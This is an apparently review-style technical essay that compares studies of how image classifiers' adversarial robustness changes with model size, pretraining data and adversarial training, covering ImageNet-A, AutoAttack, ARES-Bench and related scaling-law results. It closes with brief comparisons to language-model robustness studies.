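Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) report the most mixed results, in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, which removes differences in clean accuracy. Under L-infinity PGD, ViT-S was the hardest to fool, while the ResNets were about as robust as ViT-L and more robust than ViT-B. Under the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, ViT-L was the hardest to fool. They still conclude that transformers are more robust overall, but their PGD results support this only for ViT-S, the smallest. The PGD attack was also weak, with only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget.

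The studies agree much more about size. Aldahdooh and colleagues write that a larger network like ViT-L will not necessarily be more robust. In Benz and colleagues' PGD results, ViT-L leads ViT-B by up to six points at 0.5/255, but ViT-B is slightly more robust by their Carlini-Wagner distances, and without ImageNet-21K pretraining ViT-L is easier to fool than ViT-B at perturbations up to 1/255. The two sizes also share many weaknesses. At 16/255, perturbed images crafted against ViT-B fooled ViT-L 85% of the time and those crafted against ViT-L fooled ViT-B 91% of the time, while those crafted against the ResNets fooled either transformer less than 20% of the time.

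### Undefended encoders in 2025 and 2026

Many vision systems now reuse one large encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, and train only a small output layer for each task. DINOv2 is a family of such encoders from Meta, trained on 142 million unlabeled images. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) attacked the smallest with 50 steps of PGD at 3/255, which cut accuracy on Pascal VOC, a standard object-recognition dataset, from 94.89% to 0.0%. It reported results for the two larger encoders only on unattacked images.

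A year later, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, compared encoders with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters at the same budget of 3/255. The task was to retrieve other photographs of the building in a query picture, scored by mean average precision, which is 100% when every correct match ranks above every wrong one. Without any defence, the three encoders scored 84.5%, 88.2% and 88.9% on clean queries, and 0.46% each under PGD. Under a different attack that randomly transforms the picture at each step, they scored 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.6%. The 14-fold increase in parameters gave no useful protection at this budget, though a smaller budget might still separate the sizes.

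Tests of vision-language models vary too much at once to isolate the effect of size. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used PGD to perturb the images given to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, which answer questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean images and lost less accuracy under attack, but the models differ in design and training as well as size.

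Some comparisons include ViT-g, the giant DINOv2. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found it more stable than ViT-L under everyday image changes that were not optimised to cause errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a lower average attack success rate for each larger DINOv2. Its averages of 10% to 28% are far below the complete failure under PGD at 3/255, so the attacks were probably much milder. No published test seems to vary only the size of undefended transformers, up to a billion parameters or more, using a strong white-box attack and budgets below 1/255, where differences between sizes could still show.

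## Fifty-five models measured on both tests

Orhan ran ImageNet-A and a white-box attack on five networks of one design. Liu and colleagues ran both tests on 55 networks from eight families, in a benchmark they named ARES-Bench. Most families come in three sizes, and many of the networks have several versions that differ only in their training. Readers can therefore look separately at the effects of parameter count, extra training images and adversarial training.

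### The networks and the attack

Four of the families are convolutional: VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and ConvNeXt. The others are transformers: ViT, Swin, T2T-ViT and XCiT, whose attention layers relate feature channels to one another instead of patches. The smallest network, DenseNet-121, has 8 million parameters, and the largest, ViT-L, has 290 million. By training, the 55 divide as follows:

- 24 had standard training on ImageNet's 1.28 million images alone.
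- Nine had pretraining on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuning on ImageNet. These are the ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins, in three sizes each.
- Three learned first from pictures without labels (self-supervised pretraining) and then from ImageNet's labels.
- 19 had adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained 12 of them at a budget of 4/255 and took seven from earlier work.

The team downloaded most of the networks that had no adversarial training already pretrained, so each family came with its designers' own training recipe. Differences between families therefore reflect both architecture and training recipe.

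Liu and colleagues measured robustness by running AutoAttack on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images. For each image, they used a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack changed the label, which gave a full curve of accuracy against budget for each network. They wanted curves because earlier comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks had reached opposite conclusions at different budgets.

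### ImageNet-A accuracy by size

| Family | Parameters (millions) | Training | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 48, 84, 189 | Standard | 31.3% | 36.6% | 41.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 48, 84, 189 | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 44.8% | 54.6% | 59.8% |
| Swin | 47, 84, 187 | Standard | 33.0% | 35.8% | not tested |
| Swin | 47, 84, 187 | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 43.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
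| XCiT | 45, 80, 180 | Standard | 31.3% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| ViT | 21, 83, 290 | Standard | 8.8% | 11.4% | 11.3% |
| ViT | 21, 83, 290 | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 27.3% | 44.5% | 56.1% |

With the training images held fixed, quadrupling ConvNeXt's parameters added 10 points under standard training, or about five points per doubling. With pretraining, the same increase added 15 points, so the larger networks also gained more from the extra images. XCiT gained about half as much as ConvNeXt from the same increase under standard training.

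Extra training images raised scores more than extra parameters did. The pretrained ConvNeXt-S scored 44.8% with a quarter of the parameters of the standard-trained ConvNeXt-L, which scored 41.3%.

Clean accuracy rose much less, from 83.2% to 84.3% between the small and large standard-trained ConvNeXts, so each point of clean accuracy went with about nine on ImageNet-A. Most of that difference comes from how ImageNet-A was filtered. Scores on other difficult test sets without such a filter rose less. Pretraining raised ConvNeXt-L's score by 18.5 points on ImageNet-A but only 3.5 on ObjectNet, which shows objects at random angles against random backgrounds. No network in the benchmark scored above 31.6% on ObjectNet.

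The standard-trained ViTs seem to contradict the ConvNeXt result, since fourteen times as many parameters raised their score by only 2.5 points. The training recipe probably explains this. DeiT-base, which has the same layout as ViT-B and was trained on the same 1.28 million images, scored 28.2% in the measurements of Hendrycks and colleagues, compared with 11.4% for ViT-B here. The benchmark's self-supervised networks provide further evidence. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of a picture's patches and trains the network to reconstruct them. After this training on ImageNet's own pictures and fine-tuning on their labels, ViT-B scored 37.7% and ViT-L 50.6%.

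ViT-L thus gained 39 points with no new images, compared with 45 points from ImageNet-21K pretraining. The two gains probably overlap, so the difference between them isn't the share due to data. But the flat row for standard-trained ViTs is evidence that the recipe was poor for a large transformer, and it is little evidence about how much size can help. With the better recipe, ViT-L led ViT-B by 13 points.

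### The same networks under AutoAttack

In their appendix, Liu and colleagues report that model size correlates only weakly with adversarial robustness for standard-trained networks, and that these networks' curves lie very close to each other. They plotted these results but gave tables of white-box accuracy only for the adversarially trained networks.

RobustBench's list of results on PyPI, the Python package index, includes a standard-trained ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Shao and colleagues' copy of the largest Swin kept 4.3% accuracy at 0.26/255. A larger budget cannot raise that figure, so the copy would keep at most 4.3% at 4/255, and almost certainly none.

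Liu and colleagues attribute the bunching to the poor robustness of all standard-trained networks. This explanation holds at budgets of a few 255ths, where every score is near zero. It is less convincing at the smallest budgets, since the scores of Shao and colleagues' networks differed by tens of points at 0.26/255.

The curves separate by family. Some of the more accurate networks, including Swin-B, XCiT-L and T2T-ViT-24, lost accuracy faster as the perturbation budget grew, while ViT kept its accuracy longest. Liu and colleagues attribute ViT's advantage to a smoother loss surface around each image. The families rank in nearly the reverse order on ImageNet-A, where the standard-trained ViT-B scored 11.4% and Swin-B 35.8%.

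### Pretraining helps one family and hurts another

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made ViTs and ConvNeXts somewhat more robust to attack and Swins less robust. The most robust network without adversarial training was the pretrained ViT-L, which is also the largest network in the benchmark. This is the best evidence in ARES-Bench that scale improves robustness to attack, but the curves of the networks ViT-L leads nearly coincide.

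Pretraining raised accuracy on the natural photographs of ImageNet-A from 33.0% to 43.9% for Swin-S and from 35.8% to 51.8% for Swin-B, but it lowered both models' robustness under AutoAttack. Their parameter counts did not change. Liu and colleagues suggest that ViT has fewer built-in assumptions about images than Swin, so more data leaves it with fewer spurious features. They did not test this idea, and it does not explain why ConvNeXt, which has strong built-in assumptions, also gained from pretraining.

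The paper is inconsistent about the self-supervised networks. According to the main text, MAE pretraining lowers adversarial robustness, especially at larger budgets, while MoCo v3 raises it. (MoCo v3 trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture.) According to the appendix, both methods improve robustness.

The main text is more likely to be right. The appendix joins its two claims with "while" even though they don't contrast, so one verb seems to be a mistake. The appendix also gives the training budget of Xie and colleagues' denoising network as 8/255. The main text gives 16/255, which agrees with the 16/256 that Xie and colleagues report. If MAE does lower robustness, then ViT-L is another case like Swin, gaining 39 points on ImageNet-A but becoming less robust to attack. The comparison between MoCo v3 and MAE is weak either way, because MoCo v3 was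 used to train a ResNet-50 and MAE was used to train ViTs.

### The reverse case: adversarial training

Adversarial training has the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues trained against attacks generated with three steps of PGD at 4/255. The table compares their results with the best ImageNet-A score the same architecture reached without adversarial training.

| Network | ImageNet-A, best without adversarial training | ImageNet-A, adversarially trained | AutoAttack at 4/255, adversarially trained |
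|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.0% | 2.6% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.4% | 5.4% | 46.7% |
| ViT-S | 27.3% | 6.1% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 44.5% | 8.9% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 44.8% | 10.5% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.6% | 12.2% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 59.8% | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| Swin-S | 43.9% | 10.6% | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | 51.8% | 13.1% | 57.3% |
| Swin-L | 61.0% | 18.1% | 62.3% |

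The 187-million-parameter Swin-L scores well on only one of the two tests, depending on how it is trained. The adversarially trained version correctly labels 62.3% of images after the attack but only 18.1% of ImageNet-A. The pretrained version correctly labels 61.0% of ImageNet-A but, judging by the copy Shao and colleagues tested, almost no images after an attack at 4/255.

Adversarial training probably lowers accuracy on ImageNet-A's hard photographs mostly by lowering accuracy in general. It also lowered Swin-L's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 86.3% to 78.7%, and ImageNet-A magnifies any such loss. The ViTs allow a rough check. The adversarially trained ViT-B has a clean accuracy of 73.4% and scores 8.9% on ImageNet-A, while the standard-trained ViT-S has 74.4% and 8.8%. So in that family, adversarial training caused no visible extra loss on ImageNet-A at about the same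 clean accuracy.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is an apparent exception, scoring 2.6% on ImageNet-A against 0.1% for the standard-trained version (the table's 4.0% is from MoCo v3). But the 0.1% probably reflects the filter used to select ImageNet-A's images, and the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues retrained scored nearly as high as the adversarially trained one.

Adversarial training often helps on pictures with unnatural textures. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R from 35.4% to 40.3%, and ConvNeXt-L's from 53.5% to 59.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a loss on ImageNet-R, but their adversarially trained ResNet-50 was much weaker on clean images, with 53.8% accuracy against 66.1% for the ResNet-50 here. Liu and colleagues take the gains as a sign that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape, which survives a change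 of style. Adversarial training apparently helps little with unusual viewpoints or the odd objects in ImageNet-A.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a given architecture faces an "inherent" trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness. Their data support a frequent trade-off, but not an inherent one. Adversarial training raised ViT-B's average score on the benchmark's ten natural test sets from 35.8% to 39.1%. They treat ViT as an exception and guess that attacked images act as extra varied training data for it. That guess is reasonable because the standard-trained ViTs had a poor training recipe, and ImageNet-21K pretraining did far better than either, at 51.9%. In every family of adversarially trained networks in the table, larger ones scored higher on both tests.

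### Size gains under adversarial training

Under adversarial training, larger models clearly resist the attack better. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 55.6% to 57.3% and 62.3% across the three Swins, from 54.3% to 60.1% across the ConvNeXts, and from 34.1% to 46.7% across the ResNets. RobustBench's own runs of the same networks, on more images, gave slightly lower figures. Swin-B scored 56.16% and Swin-L 59.56%, which shrinks the step between them from 5.0 points to 3.4. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found the same trend with a different recipe. RobustBench lists its four ConvNeXts, from tiny to large, at 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%. Robustness improves further when the training data grows with the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes adversarial training of the giant ViT-g on DataComp-1B, about a billion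 web images, which beat the previous L-infinity record on ImageNet by 11.4 points under AutoAttack.

Some of the robustness gained with size in ARES-Bench may come from pretraining, though Liu and colleagues' own test suggests that the effect is small. They write that starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K let them reach larger sizes without huge amounts of computation, so the largest networks probably had pretraining that the smaller ones lacked. In their test, a Swin-B reached 57.4% accuracy under AutoAttack when it started from ImageNet-21K pretraining and 57.3% when it started from random parameters. Pretraining mainly shortened the training. Starting a ViT-B from CLIP's image encoder lowered its robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

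Training details matter about as much as size. A Swin-S with plain adversarial training scored 48.7%. Randomly distorting the pictures, blending pairs of pictures and their labels, softening the labels and averaging the parameters over training raised this to 55.6%. Swin gained the same 6.9 points from quadrupling its parameters, and blending alone accounted for 5.2 of the points gained from training changes. The ResNets had a shorter training schedule and a different optimiser from the other families, which partly explains their low scores.

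The starting parameters and the choice of distortions shift robust accuracy by a few points, too little to explain the gap between adversarially trained and standard-trained networks. At 4/255, that gap is more than thirty points for the weakest network in the table and about sixty for the strongest.

### How much fine detail each network needs

Liu and colleagues also looked for a measurable property that would explain why some networks resist attack better. They blurred each picture with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, and then let detail back in until the network labelled the picture correctly. If $f_c(x_i)$ is a bandwidth at which the network gets picture $x_i$ right, the frequency bias is the average of the smallest such bandwidths over the $N'$ pictures that the network classifies correctly when unfiltered:

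$$f_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'} \min f_c(x_i)$$

A low value means that the network can manage with coarse shapes.

| Network | Frequency bias, no adversarial training | Frequency bias, adversarially trained | AutoAttack at 4/255, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 22.8 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 30.0 | 24.9 | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 28.3 | 23.3 | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.7 | 21.9 | 60.1% |
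| XCiT-L | 28.6 | 25.7 | 49.6% |
| Swin-L | 24.9 | 20.8 | 62.3% |

Adversarial training lowered the frequency bias of every architecture that Liu and colleagues tested, which fits their view that such training pushes networks towards relying on shape. In most families, larger models also had a lower bias, even without adversarial training. The bias was 30.5 for the smallest Swin and 24.9 for the largest, although the largest was also pretrained.

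The second trend is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Swin-L without adversarial training has the same frequency bias as the adversarially trained ResNet-101, 24.9, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 should be close to zero, compared with 42.2% for the ResNet-101. Frequency bias does not order the adversarially trained networks by robustness either, since XCiT-L has the highest frequency bias in the table and is more robust than all three ResNets.

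This is probably because the test removes detail, whereas an attacker adds it. A network may recognise a blurred photo of a panda and still change its answer when someone adds a faint, fine pattern to a sharp one. Larger standard-trained networks seem to need less fine detail to recognise a picture, which should help with poor or unusual photographs, but they still respond to fine detail that an attacker adds.

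## Studies that report robustness rising with scale

Larger networks are more robust to blur, unusual viewpoints and missing detail, even after standard training. Some researchers have also concluded that vision models resist adversarial attack better as they grow. That seems to contradict the near-zero scores that Shao and colleagues, Orhan and others measured.

The claim that robustness rises with scale has a better case than those scores suggest. Someone trying to get a picture past an automatic content filter rarely has the network's gradients, and doesn't need to keep every pixel within 4/255 of the original as long as the picture still makes sense to people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 networks on large, visible changes of this kind and found that attacks succeeded steadily less often as network size increased. The study counted only photographs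 that a network had labelled correctly before the attack, so higher clean accuracy alone cannot explain the trend. If anything, this rule puts more accurate networks at a disadvantage, because the extra photographs they label correctly tend to be harder.

### Thirty-six networks and their scaling laws

The networks have between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Some learned from labels, some from unlabelled pictures and some, like CLIP, from pictures with captions. None had adversarial training. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly labelled images that a network gets wrong after the change. The team averaged it within each of six categories of change, averaged the six results, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the number of parameters $P$:

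$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(P)$$

Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore lowers the success rate by 13.4 percentage points. The formula gives about 42% for 25 million parameters and about 20% for 1.1 billion. The table compares the formula with the measurements for four of the networks.

| Category | ResNet-50 (26 million) | DINOv2-S (23 million) | DINOv2-G (1.1 billion) | PaliGemma (2.9 billion) |
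|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | 7.4% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 7.5% |
| Circle masks | 80.4% | 60.2% | 13.4% | 66.7% |
| Polygon masks | 81.9% | 39.7% | 8.1% | 51.1% |
| Objects on new backgrounds | 19.7% | 21.6% | 10.7% | 19.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 39.3% | 28.3% | 9.6% | 32.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 56.5% | 40.7% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Average | 47.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% | 32.0% |
| Formula | 42.0% | 42.7% | 19.9% | 14.4% |

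(The paper's own summary table lists 45.8% for ResNet-50 and 8.7% for DINOv2-G. Those figures seem to leave out ImageNet-R, while the 10.3% in its text includes it.)

The formula describes the average trend but predicts individual networks poorly. DINOv2-S and ResNet-50 are almost the same size, yet their averages differ by 15 points. PaliGemma, the largest of the 36, has more than twice the success rate that the formula predicts. One reason may be how the team counted parameters. PaliGemma answers questions about pictures, so its total probably includes a language model. The count for a CLIP network with a ViT-B/16 image encoder also seems to include the text encoder, since it is 149.6 million, compared with 88.3 million for ViT-B/16 alone.

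The evidence for size is strongest within the DINOv2 family, where all four networks trained on the same 142 million images. Their averages fall from 32.6% to 22.1%, 12.6% and 10.3% as the parameters grow from 23 million to 1.1 billion. The last step nearly quadruples the parameters but lowers the average by only about two points. The straight line in the logarithm of the parameter count reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the linear trend cannot hold indefinitely.

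For the number of training images $D$, the team fitted

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(D)$$

which gives about 36% at 1.2 million images and 23% at 22 billion. Bigger networks usually train on more images, however, and the two logarithms have a correlation of 0.59 across the 36 networks. A fit with both variables gives

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(D) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(P)$$

Here the effect of data almost disappears, since going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the success rate by only two points. The team describes the method as a principal component analysis, which rotates the two variables into uncorrelated ones before the fit. With both components kept, rotating back gives the same plane as ordinary regression on the original variables, so the method does not remove the uncertainty caused by their correlation.

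Comparisons at a fixed size suggest that the choice of images matters more than the second formula implies. Four CLIP networks with the same ViT-L/14 architecture average between 18.5% and 27.1%, depending on their training data. Increasing the training set from 400 million to 2.5 billion images from a single source raised the average by 2.8 points, while a network trained on 2 billion images from two other sources beat both by at least 5.8 points. The team concludes that careful selection of the images matters more than their number.

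At least one data point is doubtful. The team lists its Swin-L as trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and credits the model's good result to its architecture and training procedure. But the model was probably pretrained on ImageNet-21K, because its clean accuracy is 86.6%, almost the same as the 86.3% that Liu and colleagues measured for a Swin-L with that pretraining.

### Six kinds of change, and no search

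None of the six categories involves a search aimed at the network under test:

- The colour changes shift the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness of each photograph by a random amount within fixed limits.
- The circle masks lay a pattern of circles over the photograph, similar to those in hCaptcha puzzles, at four levels of opacity.
- The polygon masks lay one of seven fixed patterns of nested polygons over it.
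- For the new backgrounds, the team cut the objects out of 2,055 photographs and pasted them onto black or onto two kinds of computer-generated noise.
- ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R is the fixed set of paintings, toys and other renditions.

The pictures in ImageNet-R aren't altered photographs and have no clean originals, so the team estimated the success rate from the gap between accuracy on ImageNet-R and accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories. On the categories where the team could check the estimate, it was too low by 3.1 points on average.

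The team calls these attacks black-box, meaning that the attacker cannot see the network's parameters or gradients. A black-box attacker can usually still query the network and learn from its outputs, as Square Attack does within AutoAttack, but the changes here do not depend on the network's outputs. The changes are also far larger than the budgets in the near-zero results. A mask with an opacity of 128 out of 255 can change a pixel value by up to about half the range, or 32 times the 4/255 that RobustBench allows on ImageNet.

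The average success rate falls by 37 points from ResNet-50 to DINOv2-G, and the two mask categories account for 63% of that fall. The success rate of random colour changes has little relation to model size. ResNet-50 loses 7.4% of its correct answers to them, while ViT-B/16, with more than three times as many parameters, loses 11.6%.

The study also gives a hint of what even a very small search would do, because it reports the most damaging of the eleven masks for each network. Swin-L lost 75.3% of its correct answers against its worst mask, compared with an average of 22.0% over the six categories. Of the five networks with more than 800 million parameters, DINOv2-G lost 26.6% to its worst mask, and the other four lost between 66% and 97%. Two networks of about 200 million parameters, a later version of Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L, each lost less than 50%. Each network's worst mask was the same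 for every photograph. An attacker who could choose the worst mask separately for each photograph would do at least as well, and PGD chooses a separate change for each pixel.

Fine-tuning a small network on masked images brought it to about the accuracy of a larger one. The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three passes over ImageNet, with one polygon pattern laid over half of the pictures. On photographs from ten easy categories, under a different and much harsher polygon mask, its accuracy rose from 26.2% to 87.2%. DINOv2-B, with more than three times as many parameters, scored 86.5% without such training, and six human volunteers averaged 93.3%. The fine-tuned networks generalised to new shapes and rotations but did worse on colour schemes they had not trained on. The team calls this adversarial fine-tuning, but the masks don't depend on the network, so it is closer to ordinary data augmentation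 than to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

### Benchmarks that track general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked which safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They use the term in their title, *Safetywashing*, to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. If a safety benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as their general ability, a developer can improve the safety score just by building a more capable model.

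For vision models they took clean accuracy on ImageNet as the measure of capability. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which for $n$ models without ties is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones −100%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores of two American university admission tests, and they treat anything below 40% as low.

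Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 97.9% between ImageNet-A accuracy and clean accuracy across 63 networks, which means that a network's places in the two rankings typically differ by about four. This is compatible with the earlier finding that extra training images raise ImageNet-A scores by more than clean accuracy would suggest, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences and a few networks out of order hardly affect it. The bend that filtering puts in the curve relating the two accuracies does not lower it either. Ren and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-A may have captured something distinct in earlier models but is now nearly indistinguishable from overall performance.

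Robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255 had a correlation of −41.8%. They took this contrast to suggest that fixed adversarial test sets may lend themselves more to safetywashing than dynamic attacks. This is plausible, but the two correlations come from different lists of networks. The ImageNet-A list contains standard-trained networks. The PGD list contains 64 networks, nearly all adversarially trained, and 52 of them use one of four architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two widened versions of ResNet-50. These 52 differ in the perturbation budget they were trained against, which ranges from almost nothing to 8/255 under the L-infinity norm or 5 under the L2 norm.

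A larger training budget usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so the two will tend to correlate negatively across models that differ mainly in budget. The −41.8% thus reflects the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training and is very little evidence about scale. PGD at 8/255 on the 63 standard-trained networks would probably have given no useful correlation either, because nearly all of them would have scored about zero.

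Ren and colleagues reported a similar split among language models. Scores on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool the models of their time, had a correlation of 81.5% with general capability. Scores on three sets of jailbreak prompts, which try to make a chatbot answer harmful requests, had correlations between −28% and −43%. Those prompts were transfer attacks, prepared in advance and not computed for each chatbot, so by the paper's own distinction they are static too. Whether a benchmark is static therefore cannot explain the difference among language models.

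### Where the general statement comes from

Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, wrote in their abstract that earlier work showed computer vision models becoming more robust with "model and data scaling". They used this as the reason to ask whether language models do the same. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a later version of the same paper, moved the statement to the introduction, made it more specific and attached six citations. Three are for extra pretraining images and three for larger models:

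- Hendrycks and others, in a 2019 paper on pretraining, used adversarial training, first on a large dataset and then on a small one.
- Carmon and others had a standard-trained network label extra images, and then trained a second network on them to resist perturbations.
- Alayrac and others used adversarial training on images that partly lacked labels.
- Xie and Yuille used adversarial training on ImageNet networks of increasing depth.
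- Huang and others, cited for the effect of width, also studied networks with adversarial training.
- Caballero and others proposed a general formula for scaling curves, and their example on adversarial robustness appears to rest on published results for adversarially trained networks.

None of the six studies is evidence that standard training on more images, or with more parameters, makes a classifier resistant to attack. All these gains depended on a condition that was left out when the finding was shortened to a single clause in an abstract.

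In their review of related work, Howe and colleagues qualify the claim by citing Debenedetti and others (2023) and Bartoldson and others (2024), who fitted scaling laws for adversarial training and concluded that scale alone is not a full solution. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data*, Bartoldson and others trained large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with many synthetic images and attacked them with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy rose with both model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

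Howe and colleagues tested language models with and without adversarial training. They fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters to sort texts into two classes, then searched for a short string of added text that would change each answer. For the Pythia family, the search succeeded on almost every film review with the smallest model and on fewer than 20% with the largest. On spam detection, increasing size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful, and on a task of comparing word lengths, size made no difference. They concluded that size without safety training does not reliably improve robustness. With adversarial training, larger models gained more from the same number of attacked examples. ARES-Bench found the same division in image classifiers, where robust accuracy at 4/255 rose clearly with size only after adversarial training.

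### Which claims conflict with the near-zero scores

In the scaling law for the 36 networks, "adversarial" means visible changes chosen in advance, so the law can hold even for networks that lose all accuracy when an attack searches for damaging perturbations. The smallest DINOv2, for example, lost about a third of its correct answers averaged over the six categories, but its accuracy fell to zero under the PGD attack that Belousov and colleagues ran at 3/255. The datasets and output layers differ, but hardly enough to explain so wide a gap. The team behind the 36-network study proposes gradient-based attacks as future work, to test whether its trends hold.

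The studies that Howe and colleagues cite tested models after adversarial training. They measured accuracy under a search within a small perturbation budget, the same measure used in the studies that found near-zero accuracy. The two sets of results do not conflict, because the models were trained differently.

A real conflict would require larger standard-trained networks to keep more accuracy than smaller ones under a white-box attack with a budget of a few 255ths. The closest candidate is Orhan's result that Instagram-trained networks kept some accuracy against ten steps of PGD, but they lost it when the attack ran for fifty steps. A size effect could show up more easily at budgets below 1/255, but the differences Shao and colleagues measured between ViT-S and ViT-L under AutoAttack were small and changed direction with the budget.

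## A fixed set of images against a search aimed at each model

Some experiments computed an attack separately for each network, while others gave every network the same images. The table lists the main experiments of both kinds. All the networks in it had standard training, and the last column compares larger networks with smaller ones.

| Study | Networks | Parameters (millions) | Training images | Attack or test, and budget | Effect of size |
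|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3 at several widths | about 6 to 96 | 1.28 million | Search: one-step and repeated-step attacks, up to 16/255 | Most robust at an intermediate width |
| Su and colleagues | 18 networks in seven families | 0.5 to 144 | 1.28 million | Search: smallest distortion that works | Slight gain with depth within a family |
| Orhan | ResNeXt-101 at four widths | 88 to 829 | 940 million, then ImageNet | Search: 50 steps of PGD, about 15/255 | None, 0.0% to 0.3% throughout |
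| Shao and colleagues | ViT-S, ViT-B, ViT-L | 49 to 304 | 14 million | Search: AutoAttack, 0.26/255 to 2.55/255 | No consistent direction |
| Liu and colleagues | 36 networks | 8 to 290 | 1.28 or 14 million | Search: AutoAttack, smallest budget that works | Weak correlation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 26 to 61 | 1.28 million | Fixed: ImageNet-A | 2.2% to 6.1% |
| Orhan | ResNeXt-101 at four widths | 88 to 829 | 940 million, then ImageNet | Fixed: ImageNet-A | 45.4% to 61.0% |
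| Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt, three sizes | 48 to 189 | 1.28 million | Fixed: ImageNet-A | 31.3% to 41.3% |
| *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* | 36 networks | 20 to 2,920 | 1.2 million to 22 billion | Preset visible changes, no budget | Attack success falls 13.4 points per tenfold increase |

Among the search studies, only Kurakin and colleagues trained their own networks and varied nothing but the width. The others mostly used networks that different teams had already trained, usually one per size, so training recipes vary along with size. Three of these studies attacked about 1,000 images each, so a gap of two or three points can be due to chance. The largest network tested with a search had 829 million parameters, while the largest tested with preset changes had 2.9 billion.

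*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) conflicts with the search rows. It compared ViTs with ResNets under the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and found that larger networks tend to be more robust and that pretraining on more images also helps. The choice of attack may explain the conflict, since Shao and colleagues found a similar advantage for the largest DeiT and Swin under PGD, but it disappeared under AutoAttack. Aldahdooh and colleagues had mixed results under PGD at 1/255, where the larger T2T-ViT was more robust than the smaller one, but ViT-S was more robust than ViT-L.

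### An average, and an average of minima

One explanation for the split needs nothing about how networks work. ImageNet-A is a single set of photographs, chosen because an older network failed on them, whereas a white-box attack looks for new failures in every network it meets. Let $P$ be the distribution of candidate photographs and $f_0$ the ResNet-50 filter. Leaving aside the selection by hand, the ImageNet-A score of a network $f$ is

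$$A(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=y\big], \qquad D = P\big(x,y \mid f_0(x)\neq y\big)$$

and its robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

For robust accuracy, $P$ is usually ImageNet's own validation set. Replacing $f$ with a better network leaves $D$ unchanged, so every mistake the new network avoids raises $A(f)$. In the second formula, the worst $\delta$ for each image depends on $f$. A better network can correct every mistake an attacker found in the old one and still score zero if each image has another perturbation nearby that fools the new network.

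Improvement on fixed images is also fairly predictable. Liu and colleagues, citing Mania and Sra (2020), note that when the images are not too different from the training data, a less accurate network rarely gets an image right that a more accurate one gets wrong.

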